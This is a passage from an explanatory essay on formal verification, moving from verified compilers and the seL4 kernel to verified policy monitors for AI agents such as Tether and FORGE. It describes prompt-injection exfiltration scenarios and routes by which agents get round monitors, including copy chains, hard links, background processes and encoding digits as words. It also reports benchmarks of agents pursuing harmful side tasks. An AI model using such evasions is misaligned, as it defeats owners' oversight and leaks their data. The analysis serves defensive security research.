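In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code when given valid programs. This initially included CompCert, whose central stages Xavier Leroy and colleagues had proved correct in Coq. Its wrong-code errors came from the front end, which translates C into CompCert's internal language and had no proof at the time.

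Another fault came from the model of the processor. CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits PowerPC allows for it. The formal description of the chip set no limit on the number, so the proof did not rule out the error. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the result, so no wrong program ran.

By early 2011, after repairs, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even with about six years of processor time. The other compilers had many errors in their optimizing stages, the stages that CompCert's proof covers.

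This comparison is more informative than the audit of the distributed systems because the same test ran on verified and unverified programs that do the same job, so it is hard to argue that the testers looked in the wrong place. But Csmith compares only printed answers, so it cannot detect an error that all the compilers share, or a compiler that preserves a program's answers but makes its running time depend on a secret.

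### An attack on a helicopter

The US military research agency DARPA ran a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which teams used formal methods to protect vehicles from attack. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Heiser, whose group supplied the kernel, has described how the team rebuilt the software on its mission computer in three steps:

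1. They placed the existing Linux system, unchanged, in one virtual machine on seL4. Heiser notes that this step gains nothing in security, because everything an attacker wants is still inside the one machine.
2. They moved the camera software, which they trusted least, to a second Linux virtual machine, and turned the network software into a separate component outside Linux.
3. They put the remaining critical modules, and the untrusted GPS software, into separate components. Only the camera software stayed in Linux.

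DARPA hired professional penetration testers, who readily broke into the original system. In the final version, they could take over the Linux virtual machine but could not break out of it to compromise anything else. The team was confident enough to demonstrate an attack while the helicopter was flying.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about all possible attacks than a theorem. The testers had limited time and tried the methods they knew, while the integrity theorem covers every sequence of system calls. Anderson's warning about failed break-ins applies here, but the testers' failure is still some evidence of security. If an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the virtual machine has a way out, and a 50% chance that the testers would find it if it exists, their failure should reduce the 20% to about 11%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11. A better team or a longer exercise would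 reduce it further, but never to zero.

The exercise also does not isolate the effect of the proofs, because the team changed the kernel, split the software into components and limited the connections between them all at once. An unverified microkernel with the same arrangement might have resisted the same attackers. A virtual machine running Linux also needs the processor's hypervisor mode, and seL4 had no integrity proof for that mode at the time, so the theorem could not have guaranteed the result even if its other assumptions had held.

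For the same reason, the exercise tested things that no seL4 theorem covered. The testers attacked a real system, including the board's devices, startup code and wiring, and the capabilities the engineers had actually granted. If someone had mistakenly given the camera's virtual machine write access to the flight controls, the testers could have interfered with the flight. Their failure to do so is evidence against large mistakes of that kind.

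### Where proofs and audits agree

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, and testing with Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the verified stages of CompCert. The faults these studies found were in code without a proof, in specifications, in tools and in models of the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's record of defects since 2009 shows the same pattern. Independent studies add evidence that a longer list from the developers would not, because developers can easily miss errors in assumptions they wrote themselves.

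They also suggest how to divide testing effort. Further random testing of a verified function is unlikely to find much, while the few hundred lines that connect it to the network, the disk or the processor deserve more testing than they would get in an ordinary program. SeKVM complicates this slightly, since its worst errors were inside the core and its developers found them only when they tried to prove a stronger property. A functional correctness proof is a reason to test less for crashes, but not to stop looking for leaks or missing checks.

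None of these methods addresses timing channels. SeKVM's theorem does not cover side channels, the ARINC 653 proof leaves time out of what a thread can observe, and neither the 2017 audit nor Csmith measured timing leakage. The measurements on seL4 remain the better guide to that risk.

Proven isolation also does not stop a component from misusing its legitimate access. The helicopter's camera software could have falsified its own pictures, and the kernel would not have prevented it, because the software was authorized to produce pictures. Likewise, a virtual machine on SeKVM can send its owner's data to anyone. Isolation limits which parties a compromised component can reach, and a penetration test can check that limit on a real machine. Whether the component can misuse its remaining authority depends on which individual actions the policy allows.

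## Verified policy monitors for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. An agent can misuse its legitimate access in many ways. For example, a coding agent has to read its owner's files and use the internet, so a kernel policy cannot simply forbid either. But the agent may send a confidential file to a stranger, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads.

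Several research groups place a reference monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor treats the model as an untrusted program and checks each proposed action against a written policy. Some groups have proved theorems about their monitors, but as with kernels, a proof that the check decides correctly does not show that every action reaches the check. The monitor also has to determine what an action does, which is easy for a request to send an email but hard for a command that runs a Python script.

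### The same command, safe and then unsafe

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor built by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. Their running example is an agent that may read a company's confidential inventory, data/servers.csv, and may upload status reports to api.github.com, but must not send the inventory there. The agent proposes three commands:

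1. Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com.
2. Copy data/servers.csv to scratch/report.txt.
3. Upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com.

The first and third commands are identical. The monitor has to allow the first and refuse the third, because by then the report contains the inventory.

A monitor that checks each action separately cannot do this. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, both work this way. Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy for the example in each system, and both policies allowed the third command.

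Dogwood, which extends Cedar, also consults a log of past actions. A Dogwood rule can block the upload of a file that the agent copied from the inventory, but the agent can get around this rule by copying the inventory to a temporary file first. Catching two copies takes a second rule, and catching three takes a third. If m kinds of action can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three kinds of action and four copies that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies evades them all. A single rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a harmless report copied from a public template.

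### Labels that travel with the data

Tether gives every file a label and updates the labels as data moves. In the simplest version, a file is Public or Sensitive. The notation a ⊑ b means that label a is no more restrictive than label b, so Public ⊑ Sensitive. The join a ⊔ b is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Sistla and colleagues tested a policy that has four levels of confidentiality, from Public to Secret, and also marks data as Trusted or Untrusted.

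The monitor keeps a state ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

- σ(r) is the label of resource r, such as a file or a network address.
- T is the label of the agent's context, meaning the text the model has seen so far.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator.

Tether uses 11 kinds of action to describe everything an agent does. The table shows how four of them affect the labels, but omits a term for the destination folder's label.

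| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| read(a) | T becomes T ⊔ σ(a) |
| write(a) | σ(a) becomes σ(a) ⊔ T |
| copy(a, b) | σ(b) becomes σ(a) |
| uploadNet(a, h), an upload of file a to host h | None |

In the example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and everything else as Public. One rule allows uploadNet(a, h) only if σ(a) ⊑ Public. The first upload passes because the report is Public. Copying the inventory into the report changes the report's label to Sensitive, so the monitor blocks the second upload. If the agent copies the inventory through ten temporary files, the label follows it, and the same rule still blocks the upload. A report copied from a public template stays Public, so the agent can upload it.

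The label T covers data that passes through the model itself. If the agent displays the inventory on its screen, T becomes Sensitive. If the agent then types the figures into a new file, the write rule labels that file Sensitive too. The agent could also put the figures directly into a web request, so the full policy checks T before any upload or message.

This protection also blocks harmless actions. Under a strict policy, an agent that has read the inventory can no longer upload anything to an outside host, even a report it wrote an hour earlier. Tether reduces the problem by distinguishing copying a file from reading it. Copying does not show the file's contents to the model, so T stays the same. An agent that has to read confidential data and then publish a summary needs a declassifier, which Sistla and colleagues left out because their policy did not require one. They say it would be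 easy to add, and it may be, but someone would still have to establish that it releases only what it should, as with the mail filter.

### What Tether's proofs establish

People write Tether policies in a small language inside Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so it needs no separate proof that its code refines a specification. A policy is a set of rules, and the monitor refuses an action if any matching rule refuses it. A policy can also require another policy, and then both must approve an action.

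Sistla and colleagues proved four properties in Lean that hold for every policy and every system of labels:

- Adding a permissive rule cannot undo a refusal by an existing rule.
- If one policy requires another, it refuses everything the other refuses.
- The order in which the author writes the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

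The second property, called "non-bypassability", is narrower than its name suggests. It means that someone writing one policy cannot accidentally override another. The theorem does not cover an action that reaches a file without passing through the monitor.

They also proved seven properties of the particular policy they tested, which has 24 rules. These proofs have the form

for every sequence of allowed actions a₁, …, aₙ, the state reached from S₀ is not bad,

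where the policy's author defines "bad". For example, if the agent starts without Secret data, no sequence of allowed actions can bring Secret data into its context. Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the monitor refuses every attempt to gain administrator privileges. The proofs work by induction on the sequence, much as unwinding conditions extend a property of single steps to whole runs.

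A language model wrote these proofs and Lean's core checked them, but a person still has to confirm that the seven statements match what the system's owner wants.

All seven are properties of single runs, and Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot precisely guarantee noninterference. The monitor also cannot precisely control implicit flows, in which a program reveals a secret through its execution path, without copying the secret.

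Policy provers check a narrower property. NVIDIA includes one in OpenShell to verify what a policy permits. According to Sistla and colleagues, it uses the Z3 solver to check containment, meaning that one policy allows nothing that another forbids. Suppose a company sets an outer limit on what its agents may do, and an engineer writes a policy for one agent. The solver looks for a request that the engineer's policy allows and the company's limit forbids. If it finds one, the engineer can see a specific mistake to fix. But the check considers one action at a time, so it would accept a policy that allows each of the three commands in the inventory example.

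Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar tool for the Common Expression Language, in which developers write policy conditions. Google built it partly because agents now write policies. An agent may fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that the policy passes them all but fails on other inputs.

### From system calls to actions

Tether's theorems apply to a list of actions such as copy(a, b), but an agent issues shell commands. A component called Isolate translates between the two:

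1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the temporary layer.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds back each network request.
3. Isolate translates the record into actions. If a process reads one file and writes another, Isolate reports a copy, even if the written data has nothing to do with the first file.
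4. The monitor judges the actions. If it approves them, Isolate applies the changes to the real file system, and otherwise it discards them. The proxy releases or drops each network request according to the policy.

The monitor therefore treats a Python script that copies the inventory like an ordinary copy command, even though it can't tell from the command what the script does. The caution in the third step also causes false alarms. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones, so the monitor treats the agent as having read them all.

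Nobody has proved that this translation is correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it in two ways. First, a program generated random chains of file operations and turned each chain into a script, choosing at random among the many ways to move data on Linux. It then compared the labels and verdicts from running the script with the correct ones. Second, they instructed a language model to get around the monitor in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system as they fixed the gaps it exposed.

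One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. A monitor that overlooks a hard link can label one name correctly and the other incorrectly, leaving a path to the data that avoids the proper check. Sistla and colleagues also knew of two ways to move data without the usual system calls, shared memory and a Linux interface called io_uring, and Tether blocks both. Random testing cannot discover a mechanism that its designers left out of the generator, so a person or a more inventive attacker would probably have to find any third way.

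Tether's trusted computing base consists of the host's operating-system kernel, the tracing tool, the driver for the temporary layer, the network proxy, the translation, and Lean's core, compiler and runtime. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox, and assume the adversary cannot bypass or alter the monitor. The claim that no path avoids the check is therefore an assumption, with some support from testing. The host runs Linux, a kernel of many millions of lines that no one has verified as a whole. Because the agent may run any command, it can try any known attack on that kernel.

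### What "in scope" leaves out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task along with its normal work.

| Benchmark | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

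These figures include only runs that were in scope, meaning that every action ran in the foreground, Isolate could record it, and Tether had a model of what it did. This condition excludes three kinds of behaviour:

- Background processes, because the tracing stops when the foreground command ends.
- Database queries, because Tether does not follow data as it moves between tables inside a database.
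- Attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as inserting malicious code into a file that the agent is supposed to edit.

Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs on the first benchmark and 22.1% on the second require a judgment about content. No rule about labels can catch these attacks. Tether can stop the other two kinds of attack by forbidding all background processes and database connections, but that would also stop agents that need them for legitimate work. The researchers also left out runs they could not replay faithfully.

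The full score therefore shows that labels and rules can stop the kinds of attack that Tether can describe. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the researchers improved the policy by testing drafts on the benchmark runs. However, they used one set of rules for all tasks and set each task's labels without looking at the harmful side task.

Tether's overall false alarm rate of 4.7% is a bigger problem in daily use than it sounds. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 470 harmless runs for every attack it stopped. Sistla and colleagues raise this problem themselves. An owner who receives hundreds of false alarms may start to approve every action without looking.

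### Influence between messages and tool calls

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that works one level higher than Tether, on the messages and tool calls of the software that runs the agent. FORGE records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second.

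People write FORGE policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules. One policy stops an agent from sending out secrets after reading untrusted text:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event has secrets if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that has secrets.
- The monitor denies any message to an outsider that is tainted and has secrets.

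Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document that contains an attacker's hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document and then a sensitive file, and tries to email an outsider. The rules deny the email because it depends on both the document and the file. If the agent had read only the document, the rules would have allowed the email.

A graph suits this better than a log when several agents work at once, because an event may come earlier in the log without having influenced the action. The monitor waits to decide until the graph contains everything the action depends on. Without this wait, FORGE could approve an email because the record of the sensitive file had not yet arrived. In a similar SeKVM bug, a processor relied on an outdated ownership check.

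Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules deny never runs, provided that mediation is complete and the recorded facts faithfully describe what happened. Both conditions depend on code that FORGE inserts wherever the agent software calls a model or a tool. If a tool opens a network connection by itself and nobody has inserted a check there, FORGE neither detects nor blocks the connection. The inserted code, the graph, the monitor and the policy are all trusted. A language model can translate a policy from ordinary English into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation comes with no guarantee and someone must check it.

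On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, adding FORGE's policy to a defence that repeats the user's request to the model reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, 62.5% compared with 83.7%. This is probably because FORGE assumes that everything the model writes depends on the whole conversation so far, so one untrusted document taints every later message. A stricter information-flow policy allowed the agent to complete only 33.2% of the tasks.

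CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, also attach labels to data that passes between tool calls. Sistla and colleagues group them with designs that separate control of the agent's actions from the processing of untrusted data. For example, one component might plan the steps from the user's request alone, while another reads the vendor's document but cannot call tools. The hidden instruction then cannot add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt the summary, so the system needs labels to limit where the summary may go.

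According to Sistla and colleagues, these systems assume that the monitor knows in advance what each tool does. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that sends an email to a given address, but not for one that runs any shell command. For CaMeL and FIDES, the claim that no path avoids the check therefore depends on someone providing an accurate description of every tool.

### One proof for every policy in a small language

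*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a gate that combines a verified monitor with seL4 to decide which web requests may reach an application. The system does not include agents, but many of an agent's tool calls are web requests, so a gate like this could stand in front of a service that agents use.

The three researchers, at the University of Otago in New Zealand, started from security flaws in commercial and open-source gateways. In several cases the written policy was correct, but the code misinterpreted the request. OPNsense, an open-source firewall, checked whether an allowed address appeared anywhere in the requested one, so an attacker could reach a forbidden page by adding "?api/core/menu" to the end of its address.

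Their policy language is deliberately small. A request has an address p and a method m, such as GET for reading or POST for changing something. A session has a role r, a set of permissions K and a count c of recent requests. A policy has eight rules, and rule i lists an address pᵢ, a set of methods Mᵢ, a minimum role rᵢ and a set of required permissions Kᵢ. The gate accepts a request exactly when

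c < 50, and for some i: p = pᵢ, m ∈ Mᵢ, r ≥ rᵢ and Kᵢ ⊆ K.

Suppose one rule lets administrators read and change the page /api/policy, and a second lets operators read it. The gate refuses an operator's request to change the page because the first rule applies only to administrators and the second allows only reading.

The gate copies the policy, the request and the session into a 75-byte block, with each item at a fixed position. It then makes its decision by checking the block's format, which is defined as correct when the formula above holds. EverParse, a tool that generates programs for checking data formats, turned a 245-line specification into about 4,000 lines of C and used the Z3 solver to prove that the C code checks the format correctly for every possible block.

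The rules are part of the block, so this one proof covers every policy the language can express. The theorem is that for every policy π, request q and session s,

the C code accepts the block made from π, q and s if and only if the formula accepts q under π and s.

A computer checked the proof that the C code enforces the format. Iammongkol and colleagues proved by hand that the format matches the formula, by substituting the block's contents into the conditions.

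An administrator can change the contents of the rules without a new proof. Adding a new address means running the tools again, and a richer policy language would require new proofs. The language has no patterns such as "every address under api/firewall", so the policy author has to list each address. OPNsense's 201 patterns expand to 420 addresses. The deployed gate has eight rules. The solver ran out of memory at 32 rules, so the researchers verified a policy of 512 rules in 64 groups, which took about 17 minutes.

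Unused rules contain a reserved address that no valid request can have. A policy with no active rules therefore rejects every request, without a separate check that a programmer could forget to write.

The gate runs the proved definitions directly, while Cedar runs a separate engine written by hand in Rust. Cedar's developers specified the language in Lean, and they run both versions on random policies and requests to look for different answers, much as Csmith does with compilers. Random tests can miss a rare disagreement, but the method allows a much richer language and an engine written for speed. Sistla and colleagues suggest the same approach for a faster version of Tether, which would give up the advantage of running the proved definitions.

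Iammongkol and colleagues still have to trust EverParse, Z3, the C compiler and a short piece of hand-written code that copies the fields into the block. An error in that code could put a role where the gate expects a count, and the theorem would then hold for the wrong input.

### Bringing every request to the check

None of these proofs covers an action that never reaches the monitor. The systems rely on different mechanisms to prevent this.

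| System | What the proof covers | What brings actions to the check | Evidence that this works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | The policy language and seven properties of one policy | System-call tracing and a network proxy on Linux | Assumed, with tests of the translation |
| FORGE | The decision, given correct facts | Code inserted into the agent software | Assumed |
| Cedar | A Lean model, with the engine tested against it | The application that calls the engine | Left to the application |
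| OpenShell | The permissions that a policy grants | A supervisor outside the agent's workload | Depends on the sandbox |
| Gate on seL4 | Every decision of the C code | Isolation between components | seL4's proofs, in a configuration they do not fully cover |

The gate's theorem holds wherever its code runs correctly, even if requests can bypass the gate. Iammongkol and colleagues therefore divided the system into eight components on seL4 that can communicate only through declared channels. A request first passes through the network driver, the encryption software and the network protocol software, none of which is verified. A verified component then extracts the address and method from the request's text, and the gate decides whether to allow the request. The application receives only what the gate allows.

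An attacker who takes over the network software can send misleading requests, but the kernel prevents them from writing to the gate's memory or contacting the application directly. As in any seL4 system, this protection depends on how the builders distributed the capabilities. If they had left a channel from the network software to the application, perhaps from an early test, requests could bypass the gate even though the theorem about the gate would still be true.

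The researchers state that their deployment is not the fully verified configuration of seL4, because its startup code, drivers and platform code are unverified. They built it for x86, the Intel and AMD processor family, for which seL4 has a proof of code correctness but not of integrity. The network card, an Intel E1000, uses DMA, so the proofs' assumption about such devices matters. It would still matter on a processor for which seL4 has an integrity proof. The researchers tested the complete system in seven emulator runs, which can reveal broken connections between components but little about resistance to a determined attacker.

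The gate also has to use current permissions. When an administrator uploads a new policy, a second verified check confirms the uploader's role, and incoming requests wait until the change is complete. This way, no request is checked against a partly updated policy. The session's role comes from an unverified login component, which the theorem assumes is correct. If an operator loses that role mid-session, the gate will refuse the next request only if the login component reports the change.

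## How far kernel proofs reach toward governing AI agents

The gate on seL4 joins a proof about the check to a kernel that isolates the parts around it. Someone who wants to conclude from such proofs that an AI agent is under control needs an argument with five premises:

1. Every effect of the agent's software on the rest of the machine passes through the kernel.
2. The components that act on the outside world for the agent are verified too.
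3. The owner can state the policy in terms that the monitor sees.
4. The agent's authority is fixed beforehand or changes only under a proof.
5. The flows of information that the task needs do not themselves carry the harm.

The seL4 developers proved something close to the premise about the kernel. The other premises depend on the particular system, and a single false premise leaves a way to do harm.

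### An agent that answers mail

A small company wants an agent to answer its customers' mail, and runs it on seL4 in a partition of its own. Three more partitions surround it:

- Mailbox holds the incoming messages. The agent has a read-only capability to the pages that contain them.
- Gateway checks outgoing messages. The agent writes each draft to a page that the gateway can read.
- Network contains the protocol software and the driver for the network card. Only the gateway can put outgoing mail where this partition will pick it up.

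The information-flow policy is Network ⇝ Mailbox, Mailbox ⇝ Agent, Agent ⇝ Gateway and Gateway ⇝ Network, plus the scheduler's influence on every component. The agent does not need to know about this arrangement. Heiser points out that the holder of a capability cannot tell what object it refers to, so a designer can give the agent what looks like a mail service but is actually a channel to a monitor.

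If the builder meets the conditions of the confidentiality theorem, the kernel proofs support three claims. The integrity theorem rules out the agent altering or deleting a message in the mailbox. Authority confinement means that no sequence of system calls can give the agent a capability to the network card. The confidentiality theorem implies that, apart from timing effects, the contents of the mailbox can affect the data visible to the network software only through the agent and the gateway.

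These claims hold for any code the agent runs, including code it writes itself, because the theorems cover every program that could run in its partition. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a much larger proposal on this feature of proofs, under which powerful hardware would run only software with a machine-checked proof of safety. It argues that no matter how intelligent a system becomes, it cannot "do what is provably impossible".

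Kernel proofs hold as long as the machine matches the model, and under that condition a more capable agent gains nothing at the system-call interface. But it might be better than a human attacker at taking over a driver or reading a secret from cache timing, so the assumptions behind the proofs matter more as agents improve.

### Where the language model runs

The example has so far left out the language model itself. A model of useful size usually needs an accelerator, a processor such as a GPU that performs many calculations at once. Accelerators read and write main memory by DMA, so a builder who adds one has to verify its driver or rely on an IOMMU. None of seL4's verified configurations takes an IOMMU into account.

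An accelerator also has its own memory and programs, which no seL4 theorem covers. If the mail agent shares an accelerator with a payroll agent, the driver has to clear one agent's data before the other's turn. If it doesn't, secrets leak as they did through the processor registers that seL4 once failed to clear, and the kernel proofs would not reveal the leak.

The company could instead use a model on a provider's computers. The agent then needs a second path out of the machine, and each request it sends to the model carries the text of the mail it is reading. The gateway can restrict these requests to the provider, but the provider joins the trusted computing base for the secrecy of the mail. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) pointed out that someone who receives a proof about an internet service cannot tell whether it describes the system at the other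 end. Hardware that signs a record of the software it is running could narrow this gap, but the company would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

### Components that act for the agent

seL4 provides almost no services. Heiser compares it to an assembly language for operating systems, and says that drivers, network protocol software and file systems have to come from somewhere, either ported from a system such as Linux or written from scratch. Trustworthy Systems has long wanted to verify whole systems built on the kernel, and its project page lists two tools for the purpose: Cogent, a language meant to make drivers and system services easier to verify, and CakeML, a verified compiler for application-level programs.

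The argument can hold without a proof of every component. Heiser describes systems that reuse a Linux driver by running a stripped-down Linux in a virtual machine, connected to the rest of the system only through an encryption component. In the mail example, the gateway could encrypt each message for the company's mail server before passing it to the network software. If compromised, that software could delay or discard messages, but it could not read them or forge new ones. The trusted computing base would include the encryption code but not the millions of lines of Linux, provided the network card cannot use DMA to reach memory outside its own partition.

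The gateway also creates a danger known as the confused deputy. Heiser's example is a compiler that can write to a system log that ordinary users cannot access. A user named Alice tells the compiler to put its output in the password file, and the compiler overwrites the file because the operating system checks the compiler's permissions, not Alice's. If the agent could ask the gateway to attach a file by name, it could likewise send out files that only the gateway may read.

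A capability system prevents this by making Alice hand over a capability to the output file along with the file's name. On seL4, this remedy conflicts with the conditions of the security theorems, which require a well-formed policy that does not let partitions pass capabilities to each other. The builder can get the same protection by requiring the agent to copy each attachment into its own draft page, because the agent can copy only files it can read.

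No such remedy exists when the agent is the confused deputy. A prompt injection gives the agent only text, and the agent acts on it with its own capabilities. The kernel cannot distinguish a reply the owner wanted from one the attacker wanted, because both are the same operation on the same page.

### A rule the gateway can apply

Let R be a list of approved addresses and c the number of messages that the agent has already sent today. The gateway could follow the rule

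send message m if and only if recipient(m) ∈ R, size(m) ≤ 20 KB and c < 50.

The formula resembles the one behind the web-request gate on seL4, so a proof that the gateway's code follows it should be feasible. But even a simple term like R can cover more than it appears to. If R contains an address that the mail server expands into a list of 500 people, the gateway approves one recipient and the server sends the message to all 500.

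The owner really wants the agent to send no harmful messages. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss the almost identical case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Their paper defines a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, which describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They concede that harm is hard to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against giving advice the system believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs.

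An owner can use a substitute that is easier to check, such as a ban on messages that contain bank account numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can track harm well in normal use and still fail once a system optimises against them. For example, an agent influenced by an attacker could write the digits out as words to get around the ban.

The gateway could also ask a second language model whether each message looks harmful. On the paper's scale of specifications from 0 to 7, a rule written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system is at level 2, below hand-written formal rules for limited properties at level 3. A proof can still establish that the gateway sends nothing the second model rejects, but testing is needed to find out how well that model recognises harm. If it misses 2% of harmful messages and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes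 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and a better chance if they learn from each refusal.

### Tools that arrive while the agent runs

The confidentiality theorem applies to systems whose channels between partitions never change, but owners often add tools to an agent while it is running. In the example, the company might connect a calendar on Tuesday and a payment service on Wednesday.

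The Microkit, the framework that Heiser recommends for building systems on seL4, has the same restriction. The builder must list all components and their connections before the system starts, which suits cars and aircraft. In January 2025 the Microkit's proofs were still incomplete and covered an older version. Another framework, Genode, allows components to come and go, but Heiser notes that it has no assurance.

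The restriction applies to authority, not code. The theorems treat every user program as hostile, so they still hold when a partition runs a program written after the system booted. The startup program can therefore create a few empty partitions, each with one channel to the agent and one to the gateway, and the owner can later load the calendar tool into one without a new proof.

The tool's access to the calendar service then becomes an entry in the gateway's list. A theorem about the gateway that holds for every possible list, like the theorem about the web-request gate, also covers the new entry. Authority then changes in a small program that can be verified once, rather than in the kernel, where the kernel's theorem forbids such changes. This works only for tools that fit the channels prepared in advance, so a tool that needs its own device would still require a restart.

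The agent must also be unable to edit the list. The kernel can guarantee that the agent's own programs can't change it, but can't stop the agent from persuading an administrator to add an entry.

### A message that every theorem permits

On Thursday a thief sends the agent a message, posing as a supplier whose bank details have changed. The agent believes it and asks the company's accounts department to pay the latest invoice to the new account. The accounts department is on the approved list, and the agent's message is two kilobytes long and the twelfth of the day, so the gateway sends it. The company then pays the invoice into the thief's account.

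| Step | What a proof can cover | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The startup program creates the partitions | Verified initialisation, on one 32-bit Arm board | Whether the owner's description of the system is the right one |
| The agent reads the message | Correctness and integrity: it can read the mail but not change it | What it does with the text |
| The agent tries to reach the network card directly | Authority confinement and integrity | DMA and hardware faults |
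| Mail contents move toward the network | Confidentiality: only through the agent and the gateway | Timing |
| The gateway checks the draft | A separate proof about the gateway's code | Whether the rule excludes harm |
| The network software sends the message | Nothing, though isolation and encryption limit the damage | Delay and loss |
| The accounts department pays | Nothing | The harm itself |

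No theorem failed, because the policy had to let information from the mailbox reach the outside world for the agent to answer mail. Harm can also build up from messages that are each harmless, for example if the agent gives away a customer list one name at a time.

The proofs still limit what the thief can do. The thief cannot use the agent to erase the original message, or to reach the company's payroll partition if the policy contains no path to it. Complete mediation also allows a human check that the agent cannot avoid. Since every message has to pass through the gateway, the gateway can hold those that mention payments until someone approves them. On an ordinary system, the owner would first have to show that the agent had no other way to send mail.

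The builder would have trouble finding suitable hardware, because the only board with all the seL4 proofs in the table, the Sabre Lite, has a processor from 2011.

### Sandboxes in use

The agent sandboxes that companies can install today rely on ordinary kernels. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source tool of the same name that confines agents with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, or with Seatbelt on macOS. A process cannot regain a privilege that Nono has removed. On Windows, Nono works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

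Nono also gives each tool call its own authority, which expires when the call ends. A tool that needs a password receives a placeholder, and a trusted proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real password when the tool contacts an approved service. A mail tool could send mail without holding the company's mail password, so a prompt injection could not steal it. The proxy has the same role as the gateway in the example and the same limit, since a harmful message to an approved service still goes through with a valid password.

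At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft announced a similar layer for Windows. According to SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents*, a developer declares which files and network resources an agent needs, and the Windows kernel enforces the declaration while the agent runs. SC Media also calls the layer "hypervisor-backed", and a hypervisor could reduce the layer's dependence on the main kernel.

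Neither Linux nor Windows has a proof comparable to seL4's. Heiser estimates that Linux contains tens of thousands of bugs. Most are probably useless to an agent in a sandbox, but a coding agent can run arbitrary commands to search for the rest. Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked holds for sandboxes on these kernels only if nobody finds a gap in a kernel too large to analyse completely.

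A better kernel would not have prevented every recent failure. In 2026, AI laboratories attributed several cases of agents reaching outside systems to misconfigured test environments.

A builder could combine the two kinds of system, as Boeing's helicopter team did. The agent's Linux environment, with its shell, compilers and Python, would run in a virtual machine on seL4, and the gateway and the passwords would go into separate partitions. An agent that broke Linux would then control only its own virtual machine. SeKVM could serve the same purpose with less disruption, since it supports several cores and standard Linux drivers, and its theorem covers devices that use DMA. In either case the builder has to use the verified version, as Heiser warns against claiming verification for a kernel one has modified in any way.

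### The price of a proof

The seL4 proofs of correctness, integrity, confidentiality and correct translation to machine code together took about 27 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C, or roughly three person-years per thousand lines. In 2009 the correctness proof already had about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

seL4's developers put the cost of building the kernel and proving it correct at $362 per line. At that rate, a 2,000-line mail gateway would cost about $720,000, which a bank could afford but the small company in the example could not. Linux would cost more than $7 billion, if cost grew only in proportion to code size. In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) calls proofs like seL4's economically infeasible for most software modules, though without giving figures, and proposes that AI coding tools build programs from a store of modules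 that people have reviewed and certified.

Maintaining verified code adds to the effort, because even a small change can require a lot of new proof work. An agent's owners may change its tools every week, so they need a monitor like the web-request gate, whose theorem still holds when the policy changes.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do this work. They acknowledged that seL4 and its proofs had taken people "gargantuan effort", and argued that AI would have to produce such systems quickly and in large numbers. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, while checking one is easy. They also argued that splitting the problem makes the search much shorter. If a proof of length 40 has 2^40 candidates, two separate proofs of length 20 have 2^20 each, or about 2 million in total instead of 1.1 trillion.

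Kernel proofs are hard to split this way because every operation must preserve the invariants of the whole kernel, and a change in one place can break proofs in many others.

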